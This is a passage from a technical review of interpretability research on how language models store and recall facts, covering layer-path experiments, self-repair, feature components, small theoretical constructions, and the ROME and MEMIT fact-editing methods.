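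The edit produced the intended answer for 99% of capitals and 31% of chief executives. For the relations examined in detail, it worked about as well as replacing the whole state with the other subject's. The later layers therefore respond to the directions that the matrix identifies. But an edit can succeed without an accurate map. Edits changed a country's currency 98% of the time, although the currency map had a faithfulness of only 58%. An edit only has to move the subject's state far enough towards another subject's for the model's own layers to produce the new answer. Its success confirms that the model uses these parts of the state, but does not show that the model computes anything like *Ws* + *b*.

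An experiment with misleading prompts shows more clearly that a linear map can decode an answer the model does not give. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, then had it complete the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts covering many relations, the model gave the true answer only 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's linear map to the subject's state at its last mention, the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%. The state for England still held enough information for the map to produce "London" while the model answered "Oslo". It is harder to say whether the state contained "London" itself, because the map's matrix may have supplied part of the step from the country to its capital.

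## How many layers and features one fact depends on

A linear map starts from a subject state that the model has already built, so it doesn't show how many layers the model needed to build it. That number matters for whether recall is modular. Code is modular if it does one job, has a clear boundary, and can be replaced without affecting the rest of the program. Swapping experiments test whether parts can be replaced, but they don't show whether recall has a clear boundary or is spread over many layers that can partly substitute for one another.

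Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, counted the layers that individual facts need in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that the model completed correctly with a single token. They treated each layer as one step in processing the subject, which they call the entity, and searched for a small set of steps that still let the model answer correctly.

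### Locking and isolating

In one example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". The first operation, *locking*, copies the entity's state after a chosen layer into all the layers above it, so the entity's position undergoes no further processing. Locking too early makes the model output a generic word such as "The". Layer 9 is the earliest layer at which locking preserves "German", so the search is for a set of layers that ends by layer 9.

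The second operation, *isolating*, tests whether the layers below can be reduced to a few. It uses a comparison prompt with a similar entity of the same length and a different answer, here "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which gives "English". The chosen layers process Merkel's states in sequence, each taking the output of the one before. The researchers insert Gates's states at the layers in between. Otherwise, the final position, which can attend to the entity in every layer, could still pick up information about Merkel from a layer that was meant to be skipped.

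The search starts from the initial token vectors for "Angela Merkel" and skips as many layers as it can. Feeding these vectors into layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so that jump is too long. Feeding them into layer 4 gives "German", so the model doesn't need layers 0 to 3. From the output of layer 4, the longest jump that works leads to layer 8. The search continues this way until it reaches layer 9, or until locking the newest state is enough to produce "German". Hochman and colleagues call the resulting set of layers a minimal path.

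To find a second path for the same fact, the search was repeated without requiring the path to finish by the original layer. The table gives averages. Layers are numbered from 0, and the initial token vectors count as one step of each path.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Last layer of the main path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Length of the main path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
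| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80% | 83% |
| Last layer of the second path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Length of the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

These results are evidence against the idea that a single layer looks up the fact. They are weaker evidence that recall jumps between scattered layers, at least in LLaMA. LLaMA's main paths end at layer 4.6 on average. Counting from layer 0, that makes 5.6 layers available, and the average path uses 4.9 of them, excluding the token vectors. Two-thirds of these paths skip no layers. The term "non-contiguous" fits Qwen's main paths better, and it fits the second paths in both models better still.

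The search is greedy, always taking the longest jump available. A shorter first jump might allow a much longer second one, so some facts may need fewer layers than the table shows. The search may also have missed some paths. When the researchers joined the beginning of a main path to the end of a second path, at least one such hybrid worked for about a third of prompts in each model.

Inserting Gates's states could also have distorted the results, so Hochman and colleagues repeated the search but held the latest Merkel state constant across the skipped layers instead. The average length of the main paths barely changed. The second paths were similar in length but ended about three to four layers deeper, so their depth depends partly on the method.

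### What the finished state contains

Hochman and colleagues conclude that the attribute is fully available at the end of the main path. Locking supports only the weaker claim that the entity's position needs no more processing. The state there may contain "German", or only enough about Merkel for a later layer to produce "German" at the final position, as in Lv and colleagues' account. The early end points are also consistent with Agarwal's finding that the subject's position controls the answer until about two-thirds of the way up the Llama models, because a state can be sufficient at layer 5 even if the final position doesn't read it until much later.

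If the state were an ordinary function argument, we might expect it to identify the person. Hochman and colleagues inserted states from each path into a prompt designed to make the model write out the entity's name. They recovered the full name from some point along the main path in only 13% of cases in LLaMA and 9% in Qwen. The model therefore seems able to recall a fact without first forming a state from which it can write the name. However, a state that fails this test may still identify Merkel well enough for recall.

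The researchers also tested whether the state at the end of the main path (the "finished state" in the table) is enough by itself. The table shows how often the model failed to give the right answer when they controlled what the entity's position held in each layer.

| States at the entity's position | LLaMA failures | Qwen failures |
|---|---|---|
| Merkel's path as usual, then Gates's states above it | over 99% | over 99% |
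| Gates's states up to the end of the path, then Merkel's finished state above it | 45% | 56% |
| Merkel's finished state at the path's layers and above, Gates's states at skipped layers | 34% | 53% |
| Merkel's finished state in every layer | 37% | 63% |

The first row confirms that the final position depends on what the entity's position holds after the path ends. The second row amounts to a subject swap, in which a question about Gates receives a frozen copy of Merkel's finished state. This swap fails about half the time, whereas Agarwal's swaps of a single subject state in early and middle layers usually succeeded, including in the closely related Llama-3-8B. The prompts differ, and Agarwal also let the later layers continue to process the copied state, which Hochman and colleagues did not. Merkel's state is therefore "finished" only in her own prompt, where the lower layers have also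 supplied information about her. It may need more processing to override information about someone else.

Conflict with Gates can't be the whole explanation, because failures remain common in the last row, where he is removed entirely. That test has its own problem, though, since it puts a state from around layer 5 or 8 into the first layer, which never receives anything like it in normal use.

Another test gives more direct evidence that several states work together. Hochman and colleagues checked whether each layer on a path only prepares the state for the next layer, or whether other positions also need to read the entity there. At least one layer had to pass information to later positions in 50% of LLaMA's main paths and 64% of Qwen's. In about 15% of all paths, this was already true at layer 0. Information that leaves the entity's position that early is very unlikely to be a retrieved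 fact, and may be part of the name. So for many facts, the "argument" reaches the rest of the prompt in parts, from several layers. Wang and Xu's definition of the subject state, which covers layers 0 to 14, allows for this, but a description with a single subject vector does not.

### Does a second path mean a second copy?

A second path need not mean that the model stores the fact twice, because Hochman and colleagues count any path that differs from the first, and the two may share layers. The second paths rely on deeper layers overall, but they say it is unclear whether the model uses these layers to process entities in a normal run. The paths could be leftovers from training that work only when an experimenter routes the states through them.

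The second paths suggest qualifying Zhang and colleagues' explanation that models fail two-step questions because their upper layers lack usable facts. In LLaMA and Qwen, layers well above the usual ones can often take part in recall. The two findings are still compatible, because an upper layer that can process Merkel's token vectors may be unable to process an intermediate result that formed at another word.

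Models might also use extra copies of a fact for different kinds of question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) argues that models store facts partly by task format, and cites evidence that facts learned in fine-tuning, a later stage of training, end up in several layers that support different multi-step tasks. If so, models may not use a single capital-of function for every type of question. Hochman and colleagues tested only sentence completions, so the paths they found cannot show whether a model would use the same layers to answer a multiple-choice question about Merkel.

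### Self-repair

Redundancy also appears at the final position, without the experimenter inducing it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied about 1,200 factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. For each layer, they compared two measures of how much the attention output there matters. The direct effect is what this output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the attention output with one from a different prompt.

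In most layers, removing an output lowered the answer's score by less than the output's direct effect. The drop should have been at least as large as that effect, because later layers may rely on the output too. Instead, later layers changed their own contributions, which in the middle layers made up for about 70% of the loss on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attention layer adds 10 points to the score for "German". If its output is removed and later layers add 7 points more than before, the score falls by only 3.

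The compensation has two sources. Sometimes another attention layer contributes more. In the examples from McGrath and colleagues, removing the attention output of layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. The other source is late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer but lower it less when the answer has less support. Lv and colleagues found a similar MLP in the last layer of GPT-2 small. Only the first source is a backup that takes over the removed component's job. The 70% therefore overstates how much of the knowledge is redundant, especially at layer 23 of 32, where the MLPs accounted for almost all of the compensation.

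One earlier explanation for backup components was dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extends the finding to single attention heads, ordinary text and several model families. It also reports that the repair is incomplete and varies from prompt to prompt, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

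Self-repair concerns a different position and a different kind of damage from Hochman and colleagues' second paths, so it is not evidence that those paths operate normally. But both findings weaken the inference that a component played no part in recall if recall survives its removal. The model may still have been using the component until the experimenter removed it.

Layers also counteract one another in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, these additions tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2, whereas they should point in similar or unrelated directions if each layer just built on the last. Doubling one layer's addition made the next layer oppose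 it more strongly, and removing it sometimes made the next layer add something in the missing direction.

Their main model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, is one of the two that Hochman and colleagues used. In that model, a layer on a minimal path might be necessary only because it corrects the layer before it. If so, skipping both layers would do little harm. Whether a layer is necessary for a fact would then depend on which other layers are running, and the length of a path would not show how many places store the fact.

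### Components for countries and for relations

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a much tidier picture by studying features rather than whole layers. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, they looked for groups of features that represent one concept, such as China, or one relation, such as capital city. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and used sparse autoencoders to split its states into features.

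For each prompt, Deng and colleagues kept the five most active features at every token in every layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. Then they discarded any feature that is active on more than 1% of ordinary text, because such features are too general to represent China or capitals. The features that remained linked formed separate groups, which they call components. Most components had little effect on the output when removed, but two or three per prompt had a large effect. The researchers chose by hand the components to represent each concept and relation.

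They then asked the model questions in a new format and either removed components, by setting their features to zero, or amplified them, by raising their features' activity. The results for the question about the capital of China were as follows.

| Removed | Amplified | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Beijing |
| China | Nigeria | Abuja |
| Capital | Language | Chinese |
| China and capital | Nigeria and language | English |

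The last row is the most striking because "English" correctly answers a question whose subject and relation are both absent from the prompt. The components for Nigeria and for language came from different prompts, yet they combined as the functional description predicts. The table below gives the share of successful interventions for three sets of tasks, covering 10 countries, 11 words to translate and 8 verbs to transform.

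| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation into Spanish, French or German | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformations | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for country facts were similar in the larger Gemma 2 9B. Both sets of results are somewhat optimistic, because Deng and colleagues chose the amplification strength that gave the highest success rate on the same questions. In the 2B model, replacing the country worked 96% of the time at the best strength but only 54% at twice that strength.

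The components were also fairly specific. With the components for one country and relation removed, the model still answered questions about other countries and relations almost perfectly. Removing the components for verbs, however, lowered accuracy on country facts to 73%.

One country or relation still depends on many features. When Deng and colleagues intervened on only the most influential feature of each component, success on country facts fell to 83% for changing the country, 83% for changing the relation and 75% for changing both. A single feature in each component therefore accounts for much of the effect, and the component's other features make the change more reliable.

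With the China component removed, the model's top answers to the question about China's capital were "Madrid", "Warsaw", "Rome" and "Paris". With the capital component removed, they included "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai". The results do not establish that one component is a function and the other its argument, because the additive description predicts them too, with one component raising the scores of capitals and the other raising the scores of words related to China. Deng and colleagues describe the roles of the country and translation components in much the same way.

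The failures also fit the pattern that components combine best where simple addition would be enough. Amplifying the component for synonyms, antonyms or past tenses never turned a question about another transformation into one about the amplified transformation. In Xia and Kalita's linear maps, past tenses also needed more than a preference for certain words. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may capture such relations better, given that Todd and colleagues' function vectors worked for antonyms and past tenses.

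### Early relation states and late relation components

Most country components begin in the first layer. The components for the capital, currency and language relations all lie in layers 11 to 25, the upper 60% of the network. This appears to contradict Wang and Xu, who found the relation in layers 0 to 10 of two 32-layer models.

The two studies probably captured the relation at different stages. Wang and Xu's range applies to the words that express the relation, whereas layer 11 of 26 is about 42% of the way up, close to where the relation appeared in the swaps at the final position. If so, the late components likely represent the relation after it has reached the final position and begun to favour a kind of answer.

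Deng and colleagues' method of building components would also separate the two stages, because it links features that are active on the same tokens. A feature active at "capital" and one active at "is" would not correlate, even if the second got its information from the first, so the chain would break where attention moves the relation. A country's features, however, can stay at the country's own tokens through many layers and so remain linked. Selecting components by hand also favours late ones, because the researchers chose country-fact components whose removal changed the top answers in the expected way. Recording which tokens the capital component is active on would test this explanation.

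The same linking rule may affect which features count as part of a component. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that some of what a layer writes is tentative and that the next layer removes it. A feature that disappears after one layer has no successor to link to, so the components would mostly contain features that persist. This would make them good for changing the answer, but they would leave out some of what the model computes along the way.

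### Separating recall from reasoning

"Modular" can also refer to a larger division, between components for recalling facts and components for reasoning. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for such a division by comparing a model's activity on factual questions with its activity on reasoning tasks, including puzzles about unfamiliar languages. Disabling the components they associated with recall lowered accuracy on factual questions by 15% and on reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered accuracy on factual questions by 3% and on reasoning by 14%. Disabling the same number of other components lowered both by 2%.

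This is weak evidence for two separate systems. The experiment used 30 questions of each kind, so a drop of 15 percentage points is four or five answers. The abstract refers to the Qwen, LLaMA and Mistral families, but the experimental setup describes only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The layers also don't match the proposed division into early recall and late reasoning. Layers 1, 2 and 18 consistently favoured reasoning, while those that favoured recall ranged from 3 to 25. A puzzle in Chickasaw also differs from "What is the capital of France?" in length, vocabulary and format, any of which could activate different components. Even a clean separation would not explain how recall handles a subject and a relation.

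### Separate roles without separate places

Recall can have separable roles even when storage is distributed and redundant. The parameters that contribute to a fact may lie in many layers, but the states those layers produce at the subject's tokens jointly play one role, and causal abstraction allows such a group of states to count as one variable. Similarly, programs can open a file under one name even if it occupies scattered parts of a disk and has spare copies elsewhere.

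However, the description explains less as the group gets broader. Swapping all the states at the subject's tokens over fifteen layers, for example, is close to editing the prompt. Deng and colleagues' components are more informative because they are a small set of features within those states and still work in a different question. This is good evidence that a country and a relation are exchangeable parts in this kind of recall, but it doesn't show that either part depends only on specific layers, with the others irrelevant.

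Hochman and colleagues and Deng and colleagues studied different models, and it is still unknown whether a feature component covers all of a fact's paths. An experiment could combine their methods to test this, removing a country's component while the model uses the main path and again while it uses the second. If the model loses the fact on both paths, two sets of layers are producing the same representation of the country. If the model still recalls the fact on the second path, the component belongs only to the main path, and replacing it would change the fact's subject only when the model uses that path.

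## What theory and small trained models add

Nobody knows in advance how or where a pretrained model stores each fact. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing facts, then either setting a small transformer's weights by hand or training it on those facts alone. A hand-built model proves that a transformer can recall facts through a particular mechanism, and a trained one shows whether gradient descent, the usual training procedure, produces the same mechanism. Once the mechanism is known, we can also say exactly which of the four descriptions (function, record, joint lookup or sum of contributions) applies.

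### Facts as sums of products

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, treat a weight matrix as a store of key-value pairs. Each input token has a key vector *e* and each output token has a value vector *u*. To store "France → Paris", they multiply every number in the value by every number in the key, which gives a matrix called an outer product. The memory is the sum of these matrices:

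*W* = *u*(Paris) *e*(France)ᵀ + *u*(Tokyo) *e*(Japan)ᵀ + …

Multiplying *W* by France's key gives the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with France's. If the keys are all perpendicular, only "Paris" remains. But at most *d* vectors of *d* numbers can all be perpendicular, so such a memory holds only *d* facts. Random keys overlap slightly, but the memory still works as long as the right value gets the highest score.

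Two dimensions are enough to show this. Let the keys for France, Japan and Peru be vectors of length 1 at 120° to one another, and let the values for Paris, Tokyo and Lima be arranged the same way. Any two keys then have a dot product of −0.5, as do any two values, and

*W e*(France) = *u*(Paris) − 0.5 *u*(Tokyo) − 0.5 *u*(Lima)

"Paris" scores 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, while "Tokyo" and "Lima" each score −0.75. By symmetry, the correct capital also scores highest for the other two countries, so a 2 × 2 matrix stores three facts.

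Nichani and colleagues proved that with random vectors, the number of facts a matrix can store grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, *d*², if no two inputs share an output. An MLP's capacity also grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters.

### When addition is enough

This memory handles only one relation. To study several, Nichani and colleagues hid a subject token and a relation token among irrelevant tokens and asked a model for the answer. They proved that a one-layer transformer can get every answer right if either its attention parameters or its MLP parameters grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts, given some further conditions on its size. Neither component has a clear advantage in capacity, so different model families could plausibly rely on different components, as Choe and colleagues' results suggest.

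Both results assume that no two relations share an answer, just as no president is also a capital. This makes the task easier than it looks, because only "Paris" is both a fact about France and a capital, so adding the subject's scores to the relation's is enough to find it. A one-layer model without an MLP can do little more than add, so it fits the additive description almost exactly. Its last token is always the same marker, so what a head takes from "France" can depend on the relation only because the attention weights must sum to a fixed total.

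*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler solution for this case. In this solution, the answer's vector is a code for the subject followed by a code for the relation, and the attention layer produces it by adding the subject's vector to the relation's.

Additive scores can fail when relations share answers. Suppose Ann was born in Paris and works in Rome, while Ben was born in Rome and works in Paris. For "born in", "Paris" must score above "Rome" for Ann and below it for Ben. The relation contributes the same amount in both cases, so Ann's contribution must raise "Paris" relative to "Rome" more than Ben's does. "Works in" requires the opposite, so no additive scores can get all four facts right, however many parameters the model has.

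Capitals, currencies and languages never cross in this way, so experiments that use only those relations are an easy test of the additive description. A harder test would use people's places of birth, work and death.

### Pairs as keys

In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) construct an MLP that can handle crossed facts. All token vectors are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. For each pair of a subject and a possible answer, one neuron's key is the sum of the subject's vector and the vectors of any relations that connect the two. The neuron squares its input and promotes the answer.

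For the capital of France, the MLP receives the sum of the vectors for "France" and "capital". The neuron for France and Paris matches both words, so it outputs 2² = 4. A neuron that matches only one of them outputs 1. When the outputs of all the neurons are added up, the right answer scores 4 and no other answer scores more than 2. Squaring makes this a joint lookup, because matching both words in one neuron adds more to the score than matching each in a separate neuron.

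With two more neurons for each combination, the same MLP can also return the relation from the subject and the answer, or the subject from the relation and the answer. The relation is one of three interchangeable parts of a stored fact, and nothing in this memory marks it as the function.

Huang and colleagues used this memory to complete lists like "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie →". They trained a model to retrieve the relation from the examples, write it out, and look up the answer for the new subject. With the memory fixed, eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. A model can therefore infer a relation from examples and apply it to a new subject by joint lookup, if it has already stored the fact about that subject. Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues used similar lists to extract vectors that they likened to functions.

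In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) start from keys that already combine the subject and relation, such as "capital of France". Their MLP converts each key into a short code for its value, and a final matrix expands the code into a full vector. For well-spread values, the number of parameters grows at the lowest rate that information theory allows. In experiments, their MLP needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than Nichani and colleagues' construction, but MLPs trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer still.

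Storing facts efficiently does not guarantee that the rest of a transformer can retrieve them. Dugan and colleagues inserted a finished MLP into a one-layer transformer, froze it, and trained the other parts to use it. Four changes to the architecture were sufficient:

- They used the same token vectors for the transformer and the MLP.
- They removed the residual connections, so that the MLP's output replaced the state instead of adding to it.
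- They froze the rescaling step before the MLP.
- They fixed two of the attention layer's matrices so that attention passed on token vectors unchanged apart from weighting them.

Dugan and colleagues then replaced the MLP with one that stored different answers for the same keys. The transformer gave the new answers more than 99% of the time without further training, so it had learned to send keys to the MLP and had not memorized the facts elsewhere. This is modularity in a programmer's sense, but it depended on removing the running sum that every layer of an ordinary transformer adds to. Adjusting the token vectors to fit more facts into an MLP also made its output more sensitive to small changes in its input, and transformers retrieved a smaller share of the stored facts.

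### A record and a selector

Ravfogel and colleagues put the facts in the subject's vector instead. In their setting, there are *N* subjects and *R* relations, each a one-to-one map from the subjects to the same set of *N* answers. Every subject and relation is a single token, and the vectors can be chosen to suit the facts. They proved that a one-layer transformer can then recall all *NR* facts with vectors of length

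*d* = 6*R* log₂ *N* + 1

and a small MLP whose width also grows in proportion to *R* log *N*. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, *d* is 1,153. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. The total storage is still large, because every new subject needs its own vector. The saving is in the MLP, which no longer has to hold the facts.

In a small example with three people and two relations, each city has a code of two numbers: Paris is (1, 1), Rome is (1, −1) and Oslo is (−1, 1). The theorem uses longer codes. A person's vector contains one block for each relation, followed by a zero.

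| Person | "Born in" block | "Works in" block |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Ben | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Cara | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The vector for a relation is zero except for its last entry, which is 1 for "born in" and 2 for "works in". Attention adds the two vectors. For Ann and "works in", the result is (1, 1, 1, −1, 2).

For each block, the MLP calculates a penalty of 2|*j* − *ℓ*|, where *j* is the last entry and *ℓ* is the block's number. It then moves every number in the block towards zero by that amount, stopping at zero. With *j* = 2, the penalty for the "born in" block is 2, which turns both of its 1s into 0s. The penalty for the "works in" block is 0, so (1, −1) stays unchanged and the answer is Rome. The same rule gives Paris for Ben and Oslo for Cara.

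The MLP contains no information about Ann or Rome. It reads the block that corresponds to the relation, as `Ann.works_in` reads a field in a program. Ravfogel and colleagues also built a version without an MLP, in which each relation has its own attention head that copies one block. Geva and colleagues proposed a similar mechanism for pretrained models, in which attention heads extract an attribute from an enriched subject representation.

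### What gradient descent found

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. The models recalled 16 relations perfectly with vectors of 128 numbers, far fewer than the theorem's 1,153. When the researchers froze the subject vectors at random values, the models needed 512.

The same architecture also stored the facts in different places depending on whether training could adjust the subject vectors. When it could, the model learned something like a record. A separate linear map for each relation could read its answers from the subject's vector almost perfectly, even for subjects left out when fitting the map. When the vectors were frozen, the model stored the facts in its other weights, and the maps necessarily did no better than chance because the random vectors contained no facts.

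To check that the trainable model used its vectors as records, the researchers replaced every fact with a new random one. They used the linear maps to calculate subject vectors that should encode the new facts, and left the MLP unchanged. Without retraining, the model achieved what they describe as substantial accuracy, whereas an MLP that had memorized the old facts would have scored near chance. Dugan and colleagues ran the reverse test, changing the facts by replacing the MLP and leaving the token vectors alone.

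Mistakes are another way to tell a record from a lookup. With vectors of only 48 numbers, accuracy fell to 59%. Of the errors, 84% were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, like naming Ann's birthplace when asked where she works. If the errors were random, 0.37% would be of this kind. A model with frozen vectors and similar accuracy made this kind of error in 39% of cases.

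Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that these errors resemble hallucinations in large models, such as naming the wrong capital city. But a model that makes that mistake gives another country's capital, and errors of that type were rare in their experiment. A closer parallel would be answering with France's currency, "euro", when asked for its capital.

### Longer questions

A record of single facts does not directly support nested function calls. In the example above, the next call needs a record of Rome's own facts, but the selector returns the code for Rome, which contains none of them.

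A model could answer a chain of questions in one pass if each subject's vector included the answers to every possible chain, but with 16 relations there are 65,536 chains of four steps. It could also do so if every layer contained a full lookup table. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a model answering in one pass needs roughly this kind of extra size, in either its vectors or its other weights. The need for a table in each layer fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a trained model's upper layers could not use facts that had appeared in its training only in single questions.

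Writing out the intermediate answer avoids the problem. Once "Rome" is a token in the text, the model can look up its vector, which is a record of its own. One layer is then enough for any number of steps, and the vectors need to be only slightly longer than for one-step questions. In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 16 relations, one-layer models were almost perfect on four-step questions when they wrote out each step, but their accuracy dropped sharply when they had to answer directly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to direct answering, since the one-pass constructions use a layer for each step and these models had only one.

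### Learning facts from long texts

A model that can store facts compactly may not be able to learn to do so. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied this for a single relation in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*. Each training text has *L* tokens, one of which is marked. The model has to find the marked token and learn which of *V* labels belongs to it. The token vectors are random and overlap, as in Nichani and colleagues' memory model.

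For a model with attention only, trained in three steps on *n* texts, Vural and colleagues showed that learning succeeds if the number of parameters, *d*², is at least about as large as both of these quantities:

*V* and *V*^(2/3) × *L*^(8/3) ÷ *n*^(4/3)

With short texts, the first is larger, and doubling the number of facts doubles the parameters needed. If the texts grow as long as the vocabulary and *n* is only slightly larger than *V*, the second grows as *V*², so doubling the facts quadruples the parameters. More training texts partly offset this growth. Increasing *n* to *V*^1.5 lowered the measured exponent from 2.02 to 1.42.

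Training for 16 passes through the data with a standard optimizer brought the requirement close to the ideal rate, even for long texts. The three-step result therefore describes early learning, not a limit on what a transformer can eventually store. It shows that a capacity theorem alone is not enough to predict which facts a model of a given size will learn. Because there is only one relation, the result is not evidence for a record over a joint lookup.

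### Is any of these a function?

Under the strict functional description, a relation should work on subjects it was not learned from. The constructions differ in what they need before they can answer a question about a new person.

| Construction | Where the facts are | What a new person requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues, attention only | Attention weights | New entries in the attention weights |
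| Huang and colleagues | MLP | New neurons for that person |
| Dugan and colleagues | MLP | A new or rebuilt MLP |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Subject's vector | A vector containing that person's facts |

The selector comes closest to a general function, because the operation for "works in" is the same for every person and needs no retraining. But it can only return an answer that is already in the person's vector. None of these models calculates an answer from other information about the subject.

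A small model trained on random facts has no rule to learn. If nothing else about Ann makes Rome more likely than Oslo as the place she works, the model has to store the answer somewhere. Experiments of this kind can distinguish a record from a lookup, but they exclude the strict functional description by design. Past tenses and additions do follow rules, and linear maps gave the best evidence of a real operation for these relations. A fairer test would train a small model on both rule-governed and arbitrary relations and compare the mechanisms it learns for each.

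### From one layer to a pretrained model

Pretrained models differ from these small ones in where a record could be. "Michael Jordan" is usually more than one token, so no single entry in the model's table of token vectors can hold the facts about him. Earlier layers would have to assemble the record, as subject enrichment describes.

Ravfogel and colleagues found signs of this difference. They trained a one-layer model on about 184,000 sentences containing real facts. Linear maps recovered the answers more often from the initial subject vectors (71% correct) than from the states after the layer (52%). In five pretrained models, the answers were generally easier to recover from later layers than from the initial vectors. They caution that the evidence from pretrained models is only correlational, whereas in the small models they intervened on the vectors and saw the answers change.

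The number of relations also differs. The theorem's formula gives a vector of 4,096 numbers room for 34 relations if there are a million subjects. A large model could fit more, because trained models used their space much more efficiently than the formula requires and real facts are partly predictable from one another. Still, a large model can answer far more than 34 kinds of question about France, and it might keep common attributes such as the capital in the subject's state while looking up rarer ones as pairs. That would fit Rohweder and colleagues' finding that linear maps work best for relations whose answers are already prominent in the subject's state.

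## What editing recalled facts shows

Dugan et al. and Ravfogel et al. confirmed where their small models stored facts by replacing the MLP or the subject vectors, which changed the answers without retraining. Researchers have often reasoned the same way about pretrained models. They edit the place where a fact seems to be stored, and if the answer changes as intended, they count this as evidence for their account of recall. But an edit can also work by overriding a fact stored elsewhere in the model.

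### Writing a new fact into an MLP

After their causal tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a fact by altering one matrix. They treated the second matrix of a middle-layer MLP, *W*, as a store of key-value pairs. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first find its key, *k*, by averaging the MLP's neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over 50 short random texts that end with the name. Then they search for a value, *v*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalizes changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, they change the matrix so that *k* retrieves *v*:

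new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *q*ᵀ ÷ (*q*ᵀ*k*), where *q* = *C*⁻¹*k*

*C* summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*. In the simplest case, where *C* is the identity matrix and *k* has length 1, the edit changes the output for any other key by *v* − *Wk* multiplied by that key's dot product with *k*. The output for a perpendicular key does not change, and the output for a key with a dot product of 0.1 changes by a tenth of *v* − *Wk*.

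The key represents only the subject. The relation enters through the value, which the researchers fit to a question about the Space Needle's location. ROME therefore models recall as looking up a record by its subject, and it edits a fact by replacing what the MLP returns for that subject.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they had built. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new object a higher probability than the true one for 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that share the true object, it gave that object the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician", but it did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor.

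Edits generalized best when made in the middle layers at the subject's last token, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence of where and how the model stores facts. But they also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, a successful edit in layer 18 does not show that the original fact was stored there.

ROME's performance declined after about 30 edits to the same model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers. For GPT-J, it finds a state for the subject's last token after layer 8 that produces the new answer, then changes the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 so that each supplies about a sixth of the difference. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases with MEMIT and 50.2% with ROME.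 Both methods work well for a single fact, but ROME writes it into one layer and MEMIT into six, so at least one of them must store the new fact differently from the way the model stored the original.

### Edits that work where tracing did not find the fact

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing by averaging over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Tracing located many of these facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example in layers 16 to 20. If editing works by replacing a stored fact, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact.

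The researchers edited each fact separately in nine of GPT-J's 28 layers and measured success with the rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P(new object) after − P(new object) before) ÷ (1 − P(new object) before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 has a rewrite score of 0.97 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.99. ROME's edits averaged 99% in layer 6 and over 96% in every other layer tested except the last. In layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

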